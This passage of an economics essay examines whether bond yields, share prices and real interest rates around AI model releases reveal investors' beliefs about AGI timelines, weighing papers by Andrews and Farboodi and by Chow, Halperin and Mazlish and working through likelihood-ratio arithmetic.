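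Both explanations depend on shareholders gaining when a model comes out, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia clearly rose. This is only weak evidence against them because the share prices were so noisy. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found a gap between AI-exposed and unexposed shares, which is some evidence that wealth shifts towards owners of AI companies around releases.

A third reading concerns the government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that anyone who owns Treasuries is betting on productivity. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower than expected for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, mostly because the number of pensioners doesn't depend on growth. Faster growth leaves more money to repay the debt, so Treasuries become safer and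 investors accept a lower yield.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. Ten-year yields would fall by 70 basis points according to one passage of their post and 101 according to another. For the 17 releases they consider, which come from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, yields fell by nine basis points over fifteen days. Each release would have had to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points to produce that drop in yields, or roughly 0.2 points in total, which is much easier to believe than a fall of 1.47 points.

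Andrews and Farboodi doubt this explanation because the cost of insuring against an American default didn't clearly change around the releases. This objection isn't decisive, because Kung and Paron divide the expected fall in yields into lower inflation, less compensation for holding long-term bonds and a greater premium for their convenience, and none of these has to affect the price of default insurance. Lower expected inflation can't explain why TIPS yields fell, however, so the second or third part would have to explain it. The government might also spend the windfall, as it did when tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

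PIMCO takes a similar view in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, arguing that AI could lower interest rates for some years through cautious saving and better public finances while raising growth in the long run. PIMCO's view is of some interest because it is a large bond investor, but its analysis draws on both of these papers, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

Inflation-protected bonds from other countries could help separate these explanations. If American tax revenue explains the fall in yields, British real yields should fall much less than American ones. If investors everywhere have become gloomier about growth or less worried about extinction, the two should fall together.

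### Whether the market was disappointed

If the simple model is right, investors lowered their hopes for growth after each new AI model came out. But yields fell most around the releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. Investors could have been disappointed by AI models that impressed forecasters, if they had expected even more or doubted that the new abilities would raise growth. It would still be odd if the releases that most impressed forecasters also disappointed investors the most.

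Disappointment also doesn't easily explain why yields didn't rise after the other releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the average probability rose by 1.3 points around the releases that brought AGI closer and by 0.5 points around the others. Almost all of these increases come from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters have put the probability above 95% since then.

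Lenders and companies haven't behaved as if each release disappointed them. Wachter and Wachter write that the five biggest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their AI spending. Those firms kept raising their spending, and investors kept lending to the industry. Both groups may have been wrong, and a company can expect large profits from AI without expecting the economy to grow faster. But if 30 releases in three years had disappointed lenders, they would presumably have become more reluctant to lend.

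Falling yields could also reflect relief. If a release made AI look more like an ordinary product and less like a danger, investors would save more for a future they now expected to live in, and yields would fall. Treasuries and TIPS behaved differently, so relief can't be the only explanation, but it could be part of it.

Share prices can't settle it, because the formula implies small moves in either direction. Take a fall in real yields of 0.098 points, with ρ at 4% and growth at 2% to begin with:

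| What investors changed their minds about | γ | Change in belief | Change in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.5 | −0.196 points | −3.2% |
| Growth | 2 | −0.049 points | +0.8% |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 2 | −0.098 points | +1.6% |

Only the first of these moves is much larger than the index's standard error of at least 1.4%. The S&P 500 didn't clearly fall around the releases, which is weak evidence against disappointment if γ is 0.5. If γ is 2, share prices would have risen slightly whether investors had become gloomier about growth or less afraid of extinction.

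## Whether quiet markets are evidence against short timelines

It is tempting to conclude from the small reactions to GPT-4, o1 and o3 that AGI must be a long way off. The argument has five premises:

1. If timelines were short, well-informed investors would know it.
2. They would trade on that knowledge.
3. Their trades would set prices.
4. A capability jump would then move prices visibly.
5. Prices did not move visibly after GPT-4, o1 or o3.

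Therefore timelines are probably long.

The best-known argument of this kind is based on the level of interest rates instead of market reactions on launch days. It needs only the first three premises, plus the assumption that belief in transformative AI would raise real rates.

### The dilemma of 2023

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, whether the technology would make everyone rich or kill them. Those rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off, or investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit.

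To work out how high rates should have been, they took a well-known forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year by the late 2030s. They assumed a 15% chance that it would cause extinction when it came. Otherwise, economic growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. They then varied the forecast:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
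|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The risk of extinction from AI makes surprisingly little difference to the predicted real interest rate. Under Cotra's forecast, the rate would be 5.8% if transformative AI could not cause extinction and 6.3% if it were certain to. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors gave transformative AI a very low chance of arriving within ten years.

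If investors were wrong, people who knew better could have made a lot of money. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when interest rates rise by one point. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a three-point rise would cost them 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to maturity. Chow and colleagues counted only those bonds and estimated the loss at $1 trillion.

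They leaned towards long timelines, but called their argument "only one model among a mixture of models". In their later, more restrained paper, they recommend that forecasters monitor real interest rates as one way to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

The dilemma leaves out two possibilities. AGI could come soon even if investors used all the available information well, because that information may not have revealed it. Or investors may expect transformative AI without this raising interest rates. In the Maresca paper that Marginal Revolution quotes, the effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity.

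### What investors could know

Defenders of the first premise can point out that the arguments for short timelines are public, and that investors with billions at stake have strong reason to read them. Investors have also worked out things that nobody had announced. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who looked at share prices after the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954. Shares in lithium producers had risen 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had barely moved. The bomb did contain lithium, which the government had not disclosed.

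But some people already knew about the lithium, including the scientists who built the bomb and probably their suppliers. Trading can spread a fact that somebody already knows, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. An OpenAI employee might know how well the next model does on tests, but not how many more models it will take to reach AGI.

Expert opinion at the time didn't favour short timelines either. In a 2022 survey cited by Chow and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher didn't expect AI to outperform people at every task until the late 2050s. In another survey, the median economist gave a date after 2070. If AGI arrives in 2032, an investor who trusted these experts will have been wrong without having ignored any obvious evidence. So market prices add to what the surveys show only if investors judge the evidence better than the experts do. They may, since they lose money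 when they are wrong, but Chow and colleagues say that how well markets forecast distant events still needs to be tested.

Investors may have no view on AGI. The most prominent reply to the essay was that traders don't assign any probability to transformative AI, so prices can't reveal one. A commenter who trades interest rates for a large hedge fund partly confirmed this. He wrote that nobody in his market talked about AI massively raising growth, and that traders there ignore even events that are sure to happen until they are one or two years away.

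Halperin thinks investors look much further ahead. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he discusses an essay by Citrini that spread widely in February 2026. The essay described, as if from June 2028, an economy in which companies had replaced office workers with AI and consumer spending had collapsed. Shares fell after it came out, which Halperin takes as a sign of how forward-looking financial markets are. His interviewer said only that the timing fitted. Even if the essay caused the fall, its scenario was little more than two years away, which is close to the hedge fund trader's limit.

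### Whether they would bet on it

Chow and colleagues suggested two ways to profit from short timelines. One is to bet that real interest rates will rise, for example by selling borrowed shares in a fund that holds long-term inflation-protected bonds. If the fund has a duration of 20 years and rates rise by three percentage points, its price falls by about 60%, and the seller can buy the shares back at the lower price. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds.

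A bet on short timelines pays off only when other investors change their minds, and by then money may no longer matter. A trader who makes a fortune a week before human extinction, or a week before everyone becomes extremely rich, gains little from it.

Chow and colleagues replied that this objection would apply to any mispricing, because anyone who thinks a price is wrong needs other people to agree eventually. But an investor who buys an underpriced share can keep it and collect the dividends even if nobody ever agrees with her. A bet on AGI gives her nothing useful unless other people also see AGI coming, and early enough for her to enjoy the money. Knowing this, she would pay less for the bet from the start.

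A bettor who waits also has to keep paying to borrow the shares. On the LessWrong copy of the essay, a commenter reported that borrowing shares in one such bond fund cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. The 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the figure Halperin gave Mercatus Center. If the fund had a duration of 20 years, that rise would have lowered its price by about 23%. Borrowing fees over the same period would have cost the bettor 13 to 21 percentage points, more than half of the gain. Halperin thinks rates rose mainly because central banks were fighting inflation, so the bettor would have profited mostly for a reason other than AI.

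The same commenter spent nearly two months trying to sell a futures contract on interest rates in December 2032, found no takers, and settled for contracts that ended in September 2029. A small investor can find it hard to bet on where rates will be in ten years, even though Treasuries are among the easiest assets in the world to trade.

Investors can make larger bets, but these can lose a lot. Chow and colleagues calculated that a fund designed to gain three times what Treasuries lose would return 162% if rates rose by three percentage points. A commenter objected that 162% over ten years is only about 10% a year, roughly what an ordinary share fund might earn, and that the fund had lost about 85% over the previous decade. An investor who thought the two results equally likely would expect 3.3% a year. Another commenter said the fund could return the full 162% within a year if investors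 changed their minds quickly.

The other way to profit is to borrow money and spend it now, which works even if nobody else ever notices the mispricing. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5 on average. But few lenders will make a large unsecured loan that isn't due for 15 years, so for most people the only realistic option is a mortgage.

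The benefit of spending early is also smaller than it sounds. A commenter on LessWrong imagined someone with $5 million to spend over 50 years, who learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five. He assumed no interest and that each doubling of her spending would be worth the same to her. Her best plan is to raise her spending from $100,000 a year to $182,000 for five years, then spend $91,000 a year if she survives. This is only as good for her as spending 3% more each year under the original plan, or $103,000 instead of $100,000. If borrowing were even slightly expensive or inconvenient, she might keep her original plan.

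The argument from interest rates depends on whether people act on their beliefs. If everyone in her position followed the new plan, they would spend 82% more for five years and real rates would rise sharply. If nobody bothered, rates could stay low even if everyone thought the world might soon end.

Some investors do trade on short timelines, mostly by investing in AI companies. The commenter who looked into bond funds thought chipmaker shares were probably a better bet on AGI. Another commenter recalled that SoftBank had justified its technology investments partly by predicting transformative AI. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars because they expected something like another industrial revolution.

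These investors presumably think shares will still be worth owning after AGI, so the objection that money will stop mattering doesn't apply to them. Their beliefs would affect the prices of AI shares more than the price of government debt. This supports the second premise, but it makes the beliefs harder to detect, because people also buy AI shares for ordinary reasons.

### How much capital believers have

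If one trader knows that a share selling for $100 is worth $150, she can keep buying until the price reaches $150. She then has more money for her next trade, while the people who sold to her have less. This is the main reason to expect prices to reflect the views of the best-informed investors, even if they are a small minority.

It works less well when the minority is very small and the majority is confident. Suppose believers own 1% of the capital in a market and think AGI has an 80% chance of coming soon, while everyone else puts the chance at 5%. If all investors take similar risks, the price reflects roughly the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth:

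0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.75%

The chipmaker from the earlier model is worth 3 if AGI comes soon and 1 if it doesn't. Its price would be 1.115, only 1.4% higher than if the believers didn't exist. If a launch then convinced the believers that AGI was 90% likely but didn't change anyone else's mind, the price would rise by less than 0.2%. Even if believers borrowed to make their bets five times as large, the price would imply a probability of only about 8.6%.

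If the believers are right, they will get richer, but probably not fast enough to move prices much before AGI arrives. If their investments returned 30% a year and everyone else's returned 8%, they would need about 13 years to go from 1% of the capital to 10%. On short timelines, AGI would arrive before then.

Other investors also have reasons not to join them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, said that an ordinary bond trader who acts on his argument will die anyway if it is right, and will take an embarrassing loss and get fired if it is wrong. Other commenters pointed out that banks and pension funds own many government bonds because of regulations, and that a pension fund could hardly sell its long-term bonds on the grounds that there might be no pensioners in 2045.

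A conversation about OpenAI from that time suggests that knowing about short timelines may not be enough to make investors buy. A commenter reported trying to persuade a friend in private equity that the company was undervalued at $30 billion. The friend didn't dispute the commenter's short timelines, but he doubted that OpenAI would be the one to profit and said investors don't care about anything more than 15 years away. OpenAI is now worth many times $30 billion, though some of the increase is money that investors have put in since.

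That makes the earlier valuation look like a mistake, but winners are easy to pick in hindsight. The friend's doubt was reasonable, and it was about profits, which is the second explanation for the quiet markets.

### How quickly investors react

Critics of the 2023 essay often brought up Covid. If investors were slow to see a pandemic coming, which is a familiar kind of disaster, they could easily miss AGI. People in the discussion of the essay disagreed about whether investors really had been slow:

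| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early January | The Dow Jones index stops rising |
| January 26 | A post on the Effective Altruism Forum warns about the new virus |
| February 16–17 | Yudkowsky discusses the danger on Twitter |
| February 20 | Share prices start to fall sharply |
| February 21 | At least three countries outside China report ten or more new cases in a day, for the first time |
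| About March 12 | The general public catches on, by one commenter's account |

Some people who worried about Covid early made large profits, which counts against the view that markets are perfectly efficient. But the early warnings weren't obviously right at the time. One commenter took part in a mid-January forecasting tournament where only one participant thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. Another commenter first criticised investors for being slow, but changed his mind when he saw that the crash began almost exactly when the virus was clearly spreading in several countries.

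By the harshest reading, investors reacted to COVID-19 about four weeks late. A similar delay would easily explain a quiet launch day, and Nvidia's fall a week after DeepSeek R1 came out shows that delays also happen with AI news. But it can't explain why real interest rates stayed low for years while the arguments for short timelines were public. To explain that, critics would need a different reason for investors to be slow, such as the lack of a sign as clear as the confirmed COVID-19 cases in Italy and South Korea. AI researchers still disagree about what a sign of AGI would look like, so investors might wait a long time for one.

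### Launches in a market that already expects AGI

According to the fourth premise, if investors know timelines are short and prices fully reflect this, a capability jump would move prices visibly. The premise has some merit, because if AGI were a few years away, a result like o3's would be important news about when it would arrive.

But investors who are already convinced have little left to learn from a launch. If they put the chance of AGI arriving soon at 95%, the chipmaker's price is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.90. A good launch that raises their estimate to 96% lifts the price by 0.7%. Even certainty would lift it only to 3.00, a gain of 3.4%. The price would rise by about as much in a sceptical market if the estimate went from 10% to 12%. Ordinary noise could still hide a gain of that size.

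A market that had already priced in AGI could still react to news about timing. If a launch persuaded investors that AGI would arrive a year earlier than they had thought, the extra value it brings would come a year earlier too. At a discount rate of 8%, this would raise the chipmaker's price by about 5%. But if investors expected the launch and the model was as good as they had predicted, neither the expected date nor the price would change. So prices would barely move at most launches, whether the market ignored AGI or had already priced it in.

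The final premise is true only in a narrow sense. On the quieter launch days, moves in the S&P 500 and Nvidia were too small to distinguish from ordinary trading. But around releases, AI-exposed shares outperformed others and bond yields fell. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* calculates that the 2023 and 2024 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study would together have lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average of about 4.25%. As noted earlier, the open releases roughly cancel this out.

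Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. If they are right, the market wasn't quiet, and anyone who infers long timelines from quiet markets has been looking at the wrong prices. But yields fell, whereas under the simplest theory they should have risen, so it isn't clear what investors learned from the releases.

### The quiet as a likelihood ratio

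None of the first four premises is certain, so it is more useful to ask how much the quiet should change someone's mind than whether it proves anything. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of a quiet launch if timelines are short, divided by its probability if they are long. We multiply this by the prior odds, meaning the odds before taking the evidence into account:

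new odds = prior odds × P(quiet | short) / P(quiet | long)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that timelines are short, so the prior odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Suppose also that a quiet market is 90% likely if timelines are long, rather than certain, because other news sometimes moves prices on a launch day. If a quiet market is 75% likely under short timelines, the likelihood ratio is 0.75/0.90, or 0.83, and the odds fall to 0.56, a probability of about 36%. If it is only 30% likely, the ratio is 0.33 and the probability falls to about 18%.

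These two figures for quiet under short timelines correspond to different levels of confidence in the first four premises. Suppose a launch always moves prices visibly if all four hold, and is otherwise as likely to be quiet as under long timelines (0.9). The probability of quiet is then 0.9 × (1 − q⁴), where q is the probability that each premise holds, given that the ones before it do.

| Probability of each premise | Quiet launch under short timelines | Short timelines, after starting at 40% |
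|---|---|---|
| 64% | 75% | 36% |
| 90% | 31% | 19% |

Someone who finds each premise more likely than not could therefore treat a quiet launch as very weak evidence. To reach 18% or 19%, she has to be about 90% sure of each premise. That much confidence is hard to justify for the first, because experts disagree so much, and for the fourth, because a single launch has so little statistical power.

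Anyone who would have treated a jump in share prices as evidence for short timelines still has to treat the lack of one as at least slight evidence against them. In the first row of the table, prices would move visibly 25% of the time under short timelines and 10% of the time under long ones, so a visible move would have raised the probability of short timelines from 40% to about 63%.

### Why thirty quiet launches are not thirty pieces of evidence

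Calm share prices, even after many AI launches, should not make anyone nearly certain that short timelines are wrong. Multiplying the odds by 0.83 for each of 30 launches would do that, lowering the probability of short timelines from 40% to about 0.3%.

One problem is that launches bunch together, as described earlier. Andrews and Farboodi list three within a week in November 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. Even week-long event windows would overlap, so a study using them would count much of the same trading as three quiet reactions.

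The bigger problem is that the same cause could keep markets quiet at every launch, even if companies released only one model a year. If the first launch was quiet because investors had never thought about AGI, later launches will probably be quiet for the same reason. The same is true if people who expect AGI soon lack capital, or if their bets would pay off too late.

In the first row of the table, each premise has a probability of 64%, so the chance that all four hold is about 17%. Suppose that whether all four hold is the same for every launch. Then there is an 83% chance that launches under short timelines look exactly like launches under long timelines, however many we observe. The first quiet launch rules out the other 17%, and the next 29 add no further evidence. After 30 quiet launches, the likelihood ratio is still 0.83 and the probability of short timelines is still 36%.

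This is an extreme case. Investors can start to pay attention halfway through, and believers can gain capital, so a later launch provides some new information. Investors' never having heard of AGI is a less plausible explanation for a quiet launch in 2026, when newspapers were asking whether AGI had arrived, than for one in 2023. Later launches also provide more chances to detect a small reaction. But the right answer is still much closer to 36% than to 0.3%.

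### Why the level of real rates bears more directly on the question

Launch-day returns measure changes in investors' beliefs, so they can't distinguish investors who already expect AGI from investors who ignore it. The level of real interest rates can, because it should be high whenever investors expect transformative AI, whether they became convinced yesterday or five years ago.

A launch might raise a stock index by 1%, as much as it moves on an ordinary day. Chow and colleagues calculate that a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would raise the 30-year real rate by 6.5 percentage points, far more than anything in their data. A rise that large would be detectable without knowing which day investors heard the news or how surprised they were.

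To compare the two kinds of evidence, suppose again that the probability of short timelines starts at 40% and that each of the first three premises is 90% likely. If a launch visibly moves prices only a quarter of the time when all three hold, a quiet launch lowers the probability of short timelines to about 35%. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that belief in transformative AI raises real rates as it does in the simple theory, and that other causes of low rates are equally likely under short and long timelines. Low rates then lower the probability from 40% to about 25%.

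The two results aren't independent evidence, because both depend on the first three premises. If investors have no opinion on AGI, both interest rates and launch-day stock prices will be quiet. Low rates are also weaker evidence for anyone who gives the interest-rate theory less than a 70% chance of being right, and the theory's claim about extinction is its least supported part. A commenter on the 2023 essay posted a chart in which Treasury yields seemed to change little around President Kennedy's October 1962 speech during the Cuban missile crisis. This is a weak counterexample, because investors may have thought nuclear war unlikely, and many people would have survived one and still wanted savings.

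Real rates were higher by 2026 than when Chow and colleagues wrote. Halperin quoted a rate of 2.75% to Mercatus Center, the highest in 20 to 25 years, though he considered it within historical norms. That is 1.15 points above the rate at the end of 2022, about as much as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add in the 2023 calculation. The whole rise could therefore reflect a modest belief in transformative AI, but it could also come from technology companies borrowing to build data centres, or have nothing to do with AI.

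The level of real interest rates is evidence against the view that investors expect explosive growth within ten years. Halperin said that growth of 30%, or even 10%, would certainly push rates up a lot, but that an acceleration to 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. Rates had already risen by about 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably for other reasons. So if AI could do most intellectual work by 2030 but raised growth only to 5%, timelines to AGI would have been short even though real rates in 2026 would have looked much the same.
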